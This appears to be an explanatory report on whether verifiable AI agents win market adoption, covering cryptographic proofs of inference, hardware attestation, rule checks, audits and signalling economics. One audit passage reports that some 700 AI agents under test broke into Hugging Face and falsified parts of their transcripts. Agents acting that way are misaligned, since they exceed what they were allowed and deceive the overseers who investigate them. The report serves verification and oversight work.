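# Verifiable AI Agents in Competitive Markets: Do Agents That Can Prove Their Behaviour Win Adoption?

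## What is a verifiable agent, and what does it mean for a market to select it?

A verifiable agent is an AI agent that comes with evidence about its behaviour that others can check without trusting its seller. Companies already sell agents that review contracts, book travel and make payments, and some of the customers are themselves agents. Producing evidence about what these agents did takes time and money. Buyers may pay extra for it or choose a cheaper agent without it, and researchers disagree about which to expect.

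Suppose a firm wants an agent to summarise the indemnification clauses in several thousand supplier contracts. These clauses say who pays if something goes wrong. Two agents offer this service, one for $8 a contract and the other for $12. (The prices here and below are invented.) With each summary, the second agent provides a signed record, which the firm can check for itself, showing that a named model wrote the summary and a named program compared it with the original clause. The firm has to decide whether the second agent is worth the extra $4 a contract.

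### What the buyer can see

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, describe AI agents as software that perceives, reasons and acts by itself to pursue the goals of a principal, which is the person, firm or platform that deploys it. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold of tools, prompts and control logic around it. A customer normally sees neither part, and the seller can replace the model overnight without changing the listing.

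Mittal (2026) describes almost the same purchase in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*. A planning agent hires a clause-summarising agent from a public registry and gets back a tidy summary within seconds. The summary is wrong, because the hired agent runs on a small model that is good at legal prose but poor at tracking who indemnifies whom. There was no crash or warning, and the planning agent could not have spotted the problem from the listing. MCP and A2A, two widely used protocols through which agents find and call tools and one another, describe a skill by its name and its input and output formats, and have no field for how often the answer is correct. Errors of this kind also compound. If three agents in a chain are each right 85 per cent of the time and fail independently, the final answer is right only about 61 per cent of the time.

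The firm could test both agents on contracts that its lawyers have already read, but this takes up the lawyers' time, and the results apply only to the model behind the listing that day. It could also use published scores, though Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers to worry, rightly, that sellers game the benchmarks. Developers publish little about safety. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 leading agents, found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related fields it tried to fill. Only four of the 30 had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. Some of this secrecy is commercial, since a developer would rather not show rivals a system prompt that took months to refine.

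### What a proof of behaviour covers

A proof of behaviour is checkable evidence for one stated proposition about what an agent did or can do. It can be a mathematical proof or an attestation, which is a statement signed by hardware or a third party that a program ran or a test was passed. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, distinguish proof from other reasons one agent might rely on another, including the other agent's own claims, its reputation, and a stake that it forfeits if it fails. The $8 agent in the example offers a claim and the $12 agent offers a proof, but how useful that proof is depends on the proposition it supports. The four most important propositions, which people often confuse, concern who authorised the agent, which program or model ran, which rule the agent obeyed, and whether the result was right.

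Evidence of authorisation would show the firm that the agent opening its contract folder belongs to the seller it hired and has permission to be there, but not how the agent behaves. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a blockchain-based trust system for agents, notes that digital identifiers establish identity and web certificates authenticate domains, but neither covers behaviour. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a properly authorised agent into misusing its access.

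The $12 agent supplies a record of which program ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system of this type in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. It proves that a particular guardrail, a program that screens an agent's output, ran before the user received a response. The researchers state plainly that developers should not advertise this as proof of safety. One guardrail in their tests, a content filter, caught only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, and a dishonest developer can study its public code and learn to get round it. They also describe a financial-news agent that carries a valid proof but still misleads its readers. Likewise, in the contract example, the comparison program may have run exactly as the record shows and still missed the error.

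Proof that an agent obeyed a rule comes closer to what most buyers want. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent must prove, before each action, that the action keeps to an agreed contract. A small checking program blocks any action without a valid proof. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which it cannot inspect. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the checker refuses because no qualifying rating is on record, and it does not need to detect the motive. To settle what counts as a 7, the parties agree in advance on a model and a prompt, and accept the resulting verdict as the truth. The family could still end up in a bad hotel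 even with a valid proof for every booking. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi also acknowledge that enforcement cannot repair a badly written rule.

The remaining question is whether the result was right. For some tasks the buyer can check this directly, for instance by running tests on code. For other tasks, Tomašev and colleagues list outside auditors, cryptographic proofs of correct computation, and schemes that pay several agents to agree on an answer. A cryptographic proof of this kind shows that a program ran correctly on its input, but not that the legal summary it produced is true. Nor does a correct result establish the other propositions, since an agent that summarised a contract accurately may also have copied it to a stranger.

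Writers divide verification into different parts. An Internet-Draft filed with the IETF, the main standards body for internet protocols, lists five layers (identity, authorisation, attestation, evidence and trust) and argues that current practice conflates them. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, separates proof of the agent's mandate, of the data it used, of the code that ran, and of the link between later feedback and the transaction. Xie's model also shows how a flawless proof can fail to settle a dispute. Suppose a seller's agent and a buyer's agent both follow the rule that the buyer keeps 20 per cent of the value. The seller's agent puts the value at $120, so it asks for $96. The buyer's agent puts it at $100, so it will pay no more than $80. Proof that the seller's agent followed the rule doesn't resolve this, because the two sides disagree about the value, not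 the rule.

### What verification costs, and who pays

Verification cost is the total cost of making and checking the proof, including delay and lost performance. The verification cost per task is k.

Part of the cost of proof comes before the first task. The seller has to prepare the hardware or take the test. If the proof concerns a rule, someone must also write that rule in a form a machine can check, which Ciliberto and colleagues call a substantial task in itself, and both parties must make sure it captures what they meant. Reusable templates would spread this cost over many contracts. According to Mittal, attestation spreads the cost of testing in a similar way, because many buyers can rely on one careful third-party evaluation instead of each paying for their own.

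The seller also spends computing time proving each task, and the buyer, or a third party that both sides trust, must check the proof. Designers try to make proofs easy to check, even though they may be hard to produce. In the guardrail tests of Jin and colleagues, a user's check took about five milliseconds. However, such a check settles only the narrow proposition. Judging whether the guardrail is any good takes far more effort, and Jin and colleagues expect most casual users to rely on the wider community's judgement.

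The buyer bears the delay, waiting longer for each answer. Lost performance is easier to overlook. Xie counts it separately from direct cost, as a loss of flexibility, because a seller that binds itself to a provable rule gives up some actions that would have been profitable. Under proof-carrying contracts, an agent cannot take a harmless action unless it can prove the action is harmless. The buyer may then get a worse result, or the seller may have to take a longer route to the same result.

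Some invented figures show how the parts of k add up. The $12 seller spends $8,000 on setup and expects to review 10,000 contracts, or $0.80 per contract. Proving adds $0.70 and the longer route $0.50, bringing the seller's costs to $2.00. The buyer spends $0.20 on checking and loses $0.30 through delay, so k is $2.50, of which the price includes only $2.00. A smaller seller with 1,000 contracts would have to recover $8 on each for setup alone. The other $2 of the price gap arises because the $12 seller does the work more carefully, a cost that k excludes because it is unrelated to proof.

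The split matters because the party that pays for a proof is often not the one that benefits. In Xie's model, the seller pays for verification while the buyer is saved from having to inspect, so sellers may supply less verification than would be best for both. Sellers may also supply too much when evidence mainly helps them justify a higher price.

### How a market selects

Market selection is the process by which sales, profit, imitation and exit change the share of each kind of agent. If a few firms try the $12 agent and stay with it, its seller makes money and takes on more work. A competitor notices and starts to attach signed records too, and sellers that cannot do so lose orders and eventually close. Uptake, the share of tasks or buyers that go to verified agents, rises. The process can also run in reverse, with buyers moving to the $8 agent until the seller of the $12 agent quietly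 drops the records to save two dollars. Nobody has to intend either outcome, because each buyer is just picking an agent for a job and each seller is just keeping the features that bring in orders.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) credits markets with pushing producers to make things better, more reliable and cheaper. These aims can conflict, and buyers can respond only to differences they notice. They see the price on the invoice, but often find nothing there about reliability. Adoption of verified agents therefore doesn't guarantee better behaviour either, since a seller could win customers by proving something trivial about its agent, however sound the proof.

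In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when buyers cannot see quality at all. Suppose half the sellers are careful and half are careless. A careful review is worth $14 to the firm and costs $9 to supply, while a careless one is worth $2 and costs $1. A firm that cannot tell them apart will pay at most $8, the average value. Careful sellers cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave or stop being careful. The remaining reviews are worth $2, so the price falls to $2. This is called a lemons market, after the American slang for a bad used car. Careful sellers and the firm both lose out, since they would have gained from a deal at, say, $11. Mittal argues that open networks of agents have this structure, because a careless seller can copy a careful seller's listing for free.

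### Two expectations

If that explanation is right, proof appears to solve the problem. On the figures above, a verified review costs the firm $12.50, including its own checking and delay, and is worth $14, while the unverified agent at $8 leaves it no better off on average. Jin and colleagues argue that in markets where trust is low, honest developers who can prove their safety measures will gain users, though they measured their system's cost and not demand. Xie adds that buyers who face opaque sellers protect themselves with blunt restrictions, and that a credible proof lets them relax these, so more trades go through. These benefits all require the proof to track the quality that buyers care about. If careless sellers could earn the same signed record, it would not help the firm tell them from careful ones.

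The added cost of verification, k, could instead keep verifiable agents from winning adoption. Tomašev and colleagues note in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that verification adds delay and computing cost, a "reliability premium", and that without regulation, competing agents may have reason to skip expensive safety checks to beat their rivals on price or speed. They also fear that safety will become a luxury good. Buyers can have good reason to choose an unverified agent. If nine in ten unverified sellers were careful, an unverified review would be worth $12.80 on average and careful sellers could offer it for little more than $9, so a firm would be right not to pay $12 for the version with records.

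Both groups are reasoning about incentives and have no sales figures. No published study appears to have compared agents with cryptographic or formal proofs against unverified rivals in direct competition, so most of the evidence comes from substitutes such as test credentials, disclosure and warranties. The market might also split. Tomašev and colleagues suggest cheap delegation for routine jobs and high assurance for critical ones, in which case each group could be right about part of the market. Contract review fits this division awkwardly because a firm compares invoices every month but may not learn that a summary named the wrong party until a claim arrives years later, long after it chose between the $8 agent and the $12 one.

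## What can an agent prove about its behaviour, and what does the proof cost?

Two papers from 2026 report proof times of under 6 milliseconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), from the blockchain company Offchain Labs and several universities, reports that binding a server to the calculations behind an answer took 5.8 milliseconds. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking an agent's action against a set of rules took 0.44 milliseconds. At these speeds, the seller of the $12 contract summary could add a proof for far less than a cent. But the two figures are for different propositions, and neither includes all of k.

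### Spot-checking which model answered

A seller can save money by serving a weaker model than the one it advertises. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists lower numerical precision, pruned weights and altered prompts among the common practices that change a model's output without the customer knowing. Anchuri and colleagues designed their method to catch such substitutions.

A language model computes its answer in layers. Each number in a layer, called an activation, is a weighted sum of numbers in the layer before, passed through a fixed function φ (unrelated to the φ that stands for the buyer's share of a loss):

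a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i)

The method relies on a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, w_ij, fixed in advance. When the server answers a question, it also sends a fingerprint of all its activations, so that it cannot change them later. The client picks one number in the output layer at random and asks the server to reveal it, together with the activations and weights that feed into it. The client recomputes the number, then picks one of those activations at random and repeats the check one layer back, until it reaches the prompt. If the server ran a different model, the revealed numbers should fail to match the fingerprinted weights somewhere along the path.

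The client follows a whole path because related models produce similar numbers in their early layers. When Anchuri and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B, the average gap between expected and revealed numbers rose from about 0.01 in the earliest layers to 0.27 in the last.

On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, the server took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to its activations for Llama-2-7B, and the client took 12.44 milliseconds to check a path. The proof was about 3.4 megabytes. On the same machine, zkLLM, an earlier system that proves every step of the calculation, took 388 seconds. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* describes an improvement from 15 minutes to milliseconds, but the 15-minute figure is for a model with 13 billion parameters.

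The method is faster because it checks much less. It aims to show that the server did not run a model that behaves very differently from the advertised one. If a server tampered with a single activation in a layer of 4,096, one random path would miss the change 4,095 times out of 4,096. Checking more paths makes detection more likely but also makes the proof larger. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge activations for Llama-2-7B, and none of about 3.5 million path checks came close to accepting a forgery. They still regard protection against arbitrary cheating as an open problem. They also leave to future work models with reduced numerical precision, which are one of the likelier ways for a seller to cut costs. The server also has to reveal some of its weights, which a company with a secret model may refuse to do.

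### Proving every step

A full cryptographic proof covers the whole calculation. Many such proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal only that the statement is true, so a seller can show which model ran without disclosing its weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives detailed costs for a proof that is not zero-knowledge but is exact to the last bit.

The server first converts the model to use only whole numbers. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the software and the number of requests sharing a processor, so there is no single correct result to prove. The server publishes a fingerprint of the whole-number weights, runs the model and commits to the intermediate values. It then expresses each step as an equation. If a function is hard to write as an equation, the server instead shows that its input and output are paired in a fixed table.

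A procedure called sumcheck makes these equations quick to verify. To confirm a claimed total of 2ⁿ terms, the server and the verifier take n rounds. In each round, the server sends a small polynomial, the verifier answers with a random number, and the problem shrinks by half. A total of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. A false total passes only if the random numbers happen to favour the server, which is extremely unlikely. A hash function can supply the random numbers, so the buyer need not be online while the server works.

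*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) says proving is resource-intensive partly because it uses arithmetic that AI chips handle badly and partly because it involves so many intermediate values. Proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. The work fitted on one graphics card only because the prover processed the layers one at a time.

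Solberg used one RTX PRO 6000, a server graphics card, and Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. Proving a run of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) took 92.5 seconds, about 50 times as long as the run itself, which took 1.86 seconds. At $2.50 an hour for the card, the run cost about 0.13 cents and the proof 6.4 cents.

A multiple of 50 matters less when computing is a small part of the price. It would ruin a company that sells raw model output for little more than the cost of computing, but it is tolerable for a $12 contract review. If the agent called the model ten times per contract, at 4,096 tokens a call, proving would add 64 cents, close to the 70 cents allowed for it in the running example.

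Each proof is about 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. With one proof per contract, a firm with 10,000 contracts would need about 1.4 terabytes of storage and 52 hours of processor time for checking. The whole-number model is also slightly worse than the original. On a standard text, it chose the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 83.2 to 81.8 per cent. Because the proof is not zero-knowledge, around 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the system for open models and for auditors.

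According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights and handles a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 16 billion per token. One H100, a common data-centre chip, proves a batch of 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds. By default, each proof certifies only the next token. An optional setting covers a whole stored reply, but with a looser test. In figures included in Xia and colleagues' survey, the company Attestable reaches 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that Attestable labels these as alpha results, and that its system currently limits text to 16,000 tokens and rounds the model's main calculations to whole numbers.

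*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the seller's ordinary serving software and decimal arithmetic unchanged. Proving a run of Qwen3-0.6B this way took 450 seconds of graphics-card time, even though the model is roughly a fiftieth the size of Solberg's. The two set-ups differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but the results suggest that proving the model customers use takes far more computing time than proving a whole-number copy.

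All of these proofs cover only the model. An agent also opens files, calls tools and acts on the results. A proof about the model's reply does not show that the agent gave the model the right contract or filed the summary the model wrote.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can cover more of the agent with much less computing. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor. When the server starts, the processor takes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with that key, producing an attestation. The buyer's program checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the one it expects. If both checks pass, it sends its data, encrypted so that only the protected environment can read it. The fingerprint can cover the scaffold and the comparison program as well as the model. The guardrail record of Jin and colleagues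 is an attestation of this type. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related use, in which only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read customers' data.

The claim that a genuine chip loaded this particular software holds only if the manufacturer is honest and has kept its keys safe. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, warns that current designs offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a problem in a market because the machine is usually held by the seller or the seller's cloud provider, and the buyer wants proof to avoid relying on the seller's word. The workshop report also describes current systems as generally unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

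Xia and colleagues call this route fast, unlike zero-knowledge proof. Most of the expense and work falls on the seller, which has to rent or buy suitable chips and keep its software stable enough for the published fingerprint to stay valid. Every update to the agent changes the fingerprint, and someone has to inspect the new version before a buyer can learn anything useful from the attestation.

### Re-running a sample of the work

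A checker who has the model can verify an agent's replies by running the model again. The seller logs each prompt, reply and random seed, and commits to the log before learning which entries the checker will pick. The checker then reruns a random sample of entries and compares the results with the log.

If the seller uses a cheaper model for a fraction q of the jobs and the checker re-runs n jobs, the chance of catching at least one substitution is about 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Re-running 100 of the firm's 10,000 contracts would add 1 per cent to the computing bill. A seller who cheated on 5 per cent of the contracts would then escape detection less than 1 per cent of the time, but one who cheated on 0.5 per cent would escape about 60 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore suits a buyer worried about systematic substitution better than one worried about a single bad answer.

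The arithmetic holds only if an honest re-run gives the same result, and often it doesn't. *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that a graphics processor can produce slightly different totals when it adds the same numbers in a different order, and one changed token can alter everything after it. Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype at the workshop that overcomes these problems. *TOPLOC* instead tolerates small differences. The software records small fingerprints of the model's internal calculations as it writes, and another provider can check them later with a fraction of the original computation. Solberg describes the result as approximate and statistical, but it may be enough to expose a substituted model.

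A company with a closed model will not give its weights to every customer, so someone other than the buyer usually has to do the checking. One alternative is to hire two servers for the same job. If they disagree, a referee can narrow the dispute to one step of the calculation without repeating the rest. Anchuri and colleagues give a protocol for this in which the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. The buyer pays for the work twice and has to trust that at least one server is honest. Neither arrangement catches the named model's own mistakes, because a re-run reproduces them.

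### Proving that an action keeps to a rule

Formal methods, which use logic to show that a system satisfies a written requirement, address behaviour more directly. In principle, one could prove that an agent's policy, its way of choosing an action in every situation, never breaks a given rule. Wu and colleagues note that for very large models the number of cases to examine explodes. Their guardrail, like the proof-carrying contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues, checks each action before it takes effect, rather than the model itself. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that outputs carry machine-checkable certificates of compliance.

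In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, an agent may transfer money up to a daily limit of 500. Under the rules, which experts write in logical form, total outflow must not exceed the limit, and nobody may change the limit without a privilege level of at least 10. The agent must submit a structured request, such as "transfer" and an amount, rather than ordinary sentences. A fixed program turns the request into a formula and combines it with the rules and the current state of the account. A solver, a program that searches for contradictions, then checks whether all three can be true together, and the transfer goes through only if they can.

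Suppose the agent tries to move 600 in three payments of 200. The first two bring the outflow to 400, but the system blocks the third because it would take the total over the limit. Safety follows by induction. The account starts in a state that satisfies the rules, and each permitted action leads to another such state, so no sequence of permitted actions can break them.

The guardrail classified every attack and every legitimate sequence correctly with the five models that produced usable runs. A simpler access filter, which checked each request separately, took about a thousandth of a millisecond, but it was right only half the time with four of the five models because it missed split payments. A language model acting as judge scored between 43 and 100 per cent and took 15 seconds on average. Wu and colleagues present these tests as illustrations of the mechanism, not as a statistical benchmark.

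The 0.44 milliseconds cover only the solver's run time. The language-model judge's time includes writing out its whole answer, so the comparison favours the solver. The solver's figure also excludes the time the agent needs to compose its request, the human work of checking that the translation into logic preserves the meaning and, most importantly, the work of writing the rules. Suppose an engineer and a lawyer spend $3,000 of their time on rules for the contract agent. Over 10,000 contracts that is 30 cents each, while the solver, with one check per contract, would run for less than five seconds in total. A firm with 200 contracts would pay $15 per contract for the same rules, which is more than the review itself costs.

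Some requirements cannot be written as formal rules, however much a firm spends. "Open only this folder" and "send nothing outside the firm" are easy to state in logic. The firm cares about "name the party who really bears the loss", but no short list of account variables captures that. Wu and colleagues say that their approach is better suited to rights that are enumerable and non-negotiable than to broad commercial constraints. They also acknowledge that the solver proves only that an action broke none of the stated rules. An agent can therefore pass and still do harm if the experts left out a rule.

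### Whether AI makes formal proof cheaper

AI has sharply reduced the work of writing proofs, at least in mathematics. SiliconANGLE reported that an internal Anthropic model took 11 days to put Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, a job mathematicians had expected to take several years. After a failed first attempt, several dozen agents produced 6 billion tokens and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, with little human input.

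In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal applied the same idea to the cryptography behind verifiable agents. Anthropic's model Claude formalised the main theorems of VEIL, a tool that makes certain cryptographic proofs zero-knowledge while adding about 3 per cent to the proving work. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not a replacement for peer review.

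Neither example shows what verified software would cost. Wiles's theorem had a settled statement before anyone began, whereas a developer has to decide what a program should do and then show that the running code does it. FlashProve illustrates the difficulty of the second step. Its developers proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but according to Solberg they relied on ordinary testing for the programs that carry it out. A language model could also draft an agent's rules or translate its intentions into logic. Wu and colleagues caution that using a model for the translation brings back the uncertainty the solver was meant to remove, so a person would still have to check that the draft matches what the parties meant.

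### Test results and outside audits

Tests come closest to showing what the firm wants to know. An evaluator gives the agent a set of contracts with known answers, records the score, and signs a statement that this version of the agent got that score on those contracts. Anyone can verify the signature almost instantly, and the seller can attach the statement to its listing. The seller can still swap the model afterwards, so *AViD Workshop 2026* treats proof of the running model as a foundation for other evidence. Such proof lets a buyer check whether the model now in use is the one that was evaluated. A firm that wants a meaningful test score may therefore have to pay for both the test and proof of the running model.

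An audit goes further, because investigators can choose what to look at. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that some 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

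The investigation used roughly $400,000 in API credits for calls to an AI model. OpenAI supplied the credits free and did not pay METR. That sum excludes the investigators' salaries and the time of the OpenAI employees who helped them. Most audits of a commercial agent would be smaller, since this one followed an extraordinary incident, but establishing afterwards what agents did can be expensive. A bill of this size would add $40 to each contract if spread over the firm's 10,000 contracts, or less than half a cent to each task if spread over 100 million tasks.

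The evidence still had gaps. The transcripts were so long that the investigators handed much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the model they used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. The agents under investigation had successfully falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says that, apart from cases marked in the text, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, but it admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators.

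### What the cheapest proofs establish

Most of the cheap evidence shows which program or model ran. A rule check can support a statement about conduct in under a millisecond, but somebody must first pay to write the rules, and the check covers only the conduct they thought of. Tests and audits examine the quality of the work, but only for a sample, before or after the job the buyer is paying for. A seller who wants the cheapest proof to advertise will therefore tend to prove the identity of its software, and the firm will still have to find out whether that software can read an indemnification clause.

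| Technique | Proposition proved | Measured or estimated cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot-check of a model's calculations | The answer did not come from a substantially different model | Llama-2-7B on one RTX 3090: 5.8 ms to commit, 12.44 ms to check (Anchuri and colleagues) | Seller commits and reveals some weights; buyer checks and bears the risk of subtler cheating |
| Full cryptographic proof | A committed model produced exactly this reply to this prompt | Qwen2.5-32B on one RTX PRO 6000: 92.5 s and 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens (Solberg) | Seller pays for proving; buyer stores and checks the proof and gets a slightly less accurate model |
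| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded this software | About 5 ms to check in the guardrail tests of Jin and colleagues; suitable chips are extra | Seller pays for the hardware; buyer relies on its manufacturer |
| Re-running a sample | The named model gave the sampled answers | Sampling 1 per cent of jobs adds about 1 per cent to computing | Whoever hires the checker |
| Formal check of each action | The action broke none of the stated rules | 0.44 ms for the solver alone (Wu and colleagues); writing the rules is extra | Whoever writes the rules; buyer and seller both lose harmless actions that the rules forbid |
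| Signed test result | This version achieved this score on this test | One evaluation, repeated when the agent changes | Seller or evaluator, spread over many buyers |
| Outside audit | What investigators concluded from the records they saw | About $400,000 in API credits for one incident (METR) | OpenAI supplied the credits; METR took no payment from it |

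## When does a proof pay for itself?

This invented example uses simpler numbers than the contract review. An agent does a task for $1.00 without verification or $1.30 with it, so k is $0.30. Without verification, the agent fails on 2 per cent of tasks and each failure costs $40, so the expected loss is $0.80 per task. Verification blocks three out of four bad results before they do damage, which cuts the failure rate to 0.5 per cent and the expected loss to $0.20. The proof therefore saves $0.60 per task, twice what it costs.

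Whether anyone buys it depends on who loses the $40. The buyer's share of the loss, φ, is the fraction of the harm that the buyer foresees and bears. If sellers charge exactly what the task costs them, the buyer compares $1.30 + φ × $0.20 with $1.00 + φ × $0.80, and chooses the verified agent only if

φ × $0.60 ≥ $0.30

| Buyer's share of the loss (φ) | Unverified: price plus buyer's expected loss | Verified: price plus buyer's expected loss | Buyer's choice |
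|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.80 | $1.50 | Verified |
| 0.5 | $1.40 | $1.40 | Either |
| 0.4 | $1.32 | $1.38 | Unverified |

At φ = 0.4 the buyer saves 6 cents by skipping the proof, but this raises the full cost of the task, including losses to other people, by 30 cents. A buyer can easily end up at 0.4, either because it bears every loss but expects only two-fifths of the failures that will happen, or because it foresees every failure but its customers bear 60 per cent of the damage.

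The cost of a failure matters as much as φ. A buyer with φ = 1 breaks even when a failure costs $20, and one with φ = 0.4 when it costs $50. Both also limit what a seller can charge. A buyer with φ = 1 would pay up to $1.60 for the verified task, leaving the seller a profit of up to $0.30, but one with φ = 0.4 would pay at most $1.24, and the seller would lose money.

All this assumes that the buyer knows both failure rates. Usually it has only the sellers' claims to go on.

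### When claims are free

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel prize that Akerlof shared, states that good sellers leave a lemons market when the average value of what is on offer is less than their own cost. If a share s of sellers in the contract example is careful, the average review is worth $2 + $12s to the firm. Careful sellers, whose cost is $9, therefore stay only if they make up at least 58 per cent of the market.

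*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) also describes a market that fails completely. The quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that. At a price p of up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is therefore p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer. Buyers won't pay p, whatever it is, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

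In Mittal's formal model, a good agent succeeds with probability r_H and a bad one with probability r_L, and an agent earns more when callers (the agents or people who hire it) believe it is more reliable. Mittal's first theorem is that when publishing a claim is free, no claim can separate good agents from bad ones. If callers trusted one claim more than another, agents making the less trusted claim would switch at no cost until the trusted claim no longer distinguished good agents from bad, so callers can only treat every agent as average.

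The effect on investment is worse. Suppose agents can pay to become reliable. One agent is too small to change the average, so it earns the same revenue whether or not it pays. No agent therefore pays, and reliability falls to r_L across the market. Unlike Akerlof's good sellers, who leave the market, Mittal's can stay and stop investing in reliability. The result depends on the strong assumption that reliability affects an agent's revenue only through what callers believe beforehand. It would be weaker if callers learned from past results and returned to good agents.

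### What a credential has to cost

Mittal then adds a credential, which is a passed challenge or a signed test result rather than a cryptographic proof. It costs a good agent c_H and a bad agent c_H + c, where c is the extra cost of faking competence. The overclaim gain, g, is what a bad agent earns by passing as a good one.

Mittal's simulation uses reliabilities of 92 and 55 per cent. If an agent earns $0.92 per task when callers believe it is good and $0.55 when they believe it is bad, then g is the difference, $0.37. Assume c_H is $0.10.

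A good agent that buys the credential keeps $0.92 − $0.10 = $0.82. If it doesn't buy the credential, callers take it for a bad agent and pay $0.55, so it buys. In general, good agents buy the credential only if c_H is at most g.

A bad agent that fakes the credential keeps $0.82 − c, against $0.55 if it stays honest. Faking leaves it worse off only if c is more than $0.27, or in general more than g − c_H. With c at $0.20, a bad agent would keep $0.62 by faking, so it would fake, and callers could no longer learn anything from the credential. With c at $0.30, it would keep only $0.52, so it would stay honest. Good and bad agents would then behave differently and callers could tell them apart, which is called a separating equilibrium.

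If c_H rises to $0.40, a good agent with the credential keeps $0.52, which is less than the $0.55 it would get if callers thought it was bad. No good agent then buys the credential, however hard it is to fake. Bad agents don't buy it either, so callers can't use it to tell the two apart, and agents lose the reason to invest in reliability.

Even when a credential works, its cost reduces an agent's reward for being good. Mittal shows that an agent will pay to become reliable only if doing so costs no more than g − c_H, or $0.27 here. An agent that could become reliable for $0.30 would do so if callers could see its quality without a test, but not if it also had to pay for the test.

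These conditions come from an argument about education in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains it, schooling in Spence's model teaches nothing useful, but able workers find it easier. Employers can therefore treat schooling as a sign of ability if they require enough to deter less able workers, but not so much that it deters able workers too.

A test for agents works the same way. Suppose each question costs a good agent 1 cent and a bad agent 4 cents. Ten questions cost a bad agent $0.40, more than the $0.37 it could gain, so it won't take the test. A good agent would take a test of up to 37 questions, so any length from 10 to 37 separates the two. But a 20-question test costs each good agent 10 cents more than a 10-question test and gives callers no more information. A 40-question test is the c_H = $0.40 case, in which no agent takes the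 test.

Spence also found that the same market can settle into a state where nobody signals. If employers think schooling means nothing, they pay everyone the average wage and nobody studies, so employers never see evidence that they are wrong. Mittal argues that agents would escape this outcome because a good agent could buy the credential, and callers should realise that only a good agent would find it worth the money.

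That argument fails if most agents are already good. When half of them are, an agent without a credential earns the average, about $0.74, so a good agent does better by paying for the test and keeping $0.82. When four in five are good, the average is about $0.85 and the test is a waste of money. With these figures, the test stops being worth buying once about 73 per cent of agents are good. So a proof can be affordable, accurate and hard to fake, and still nobody will buy it, because trusting everyone works well enough. Such a market may not last, though, because good agents will gradually stop paying for reliability if it is expensive and brings no extra pay.

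### When the buyer does the checking

Some buyers test what they receive instead of asking for a credential. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller that offers several versions of a machine-learning model. The buyer orders a good version, the seller decides which version to deliver, and the buyer decides whether to test it on its own data before paying.

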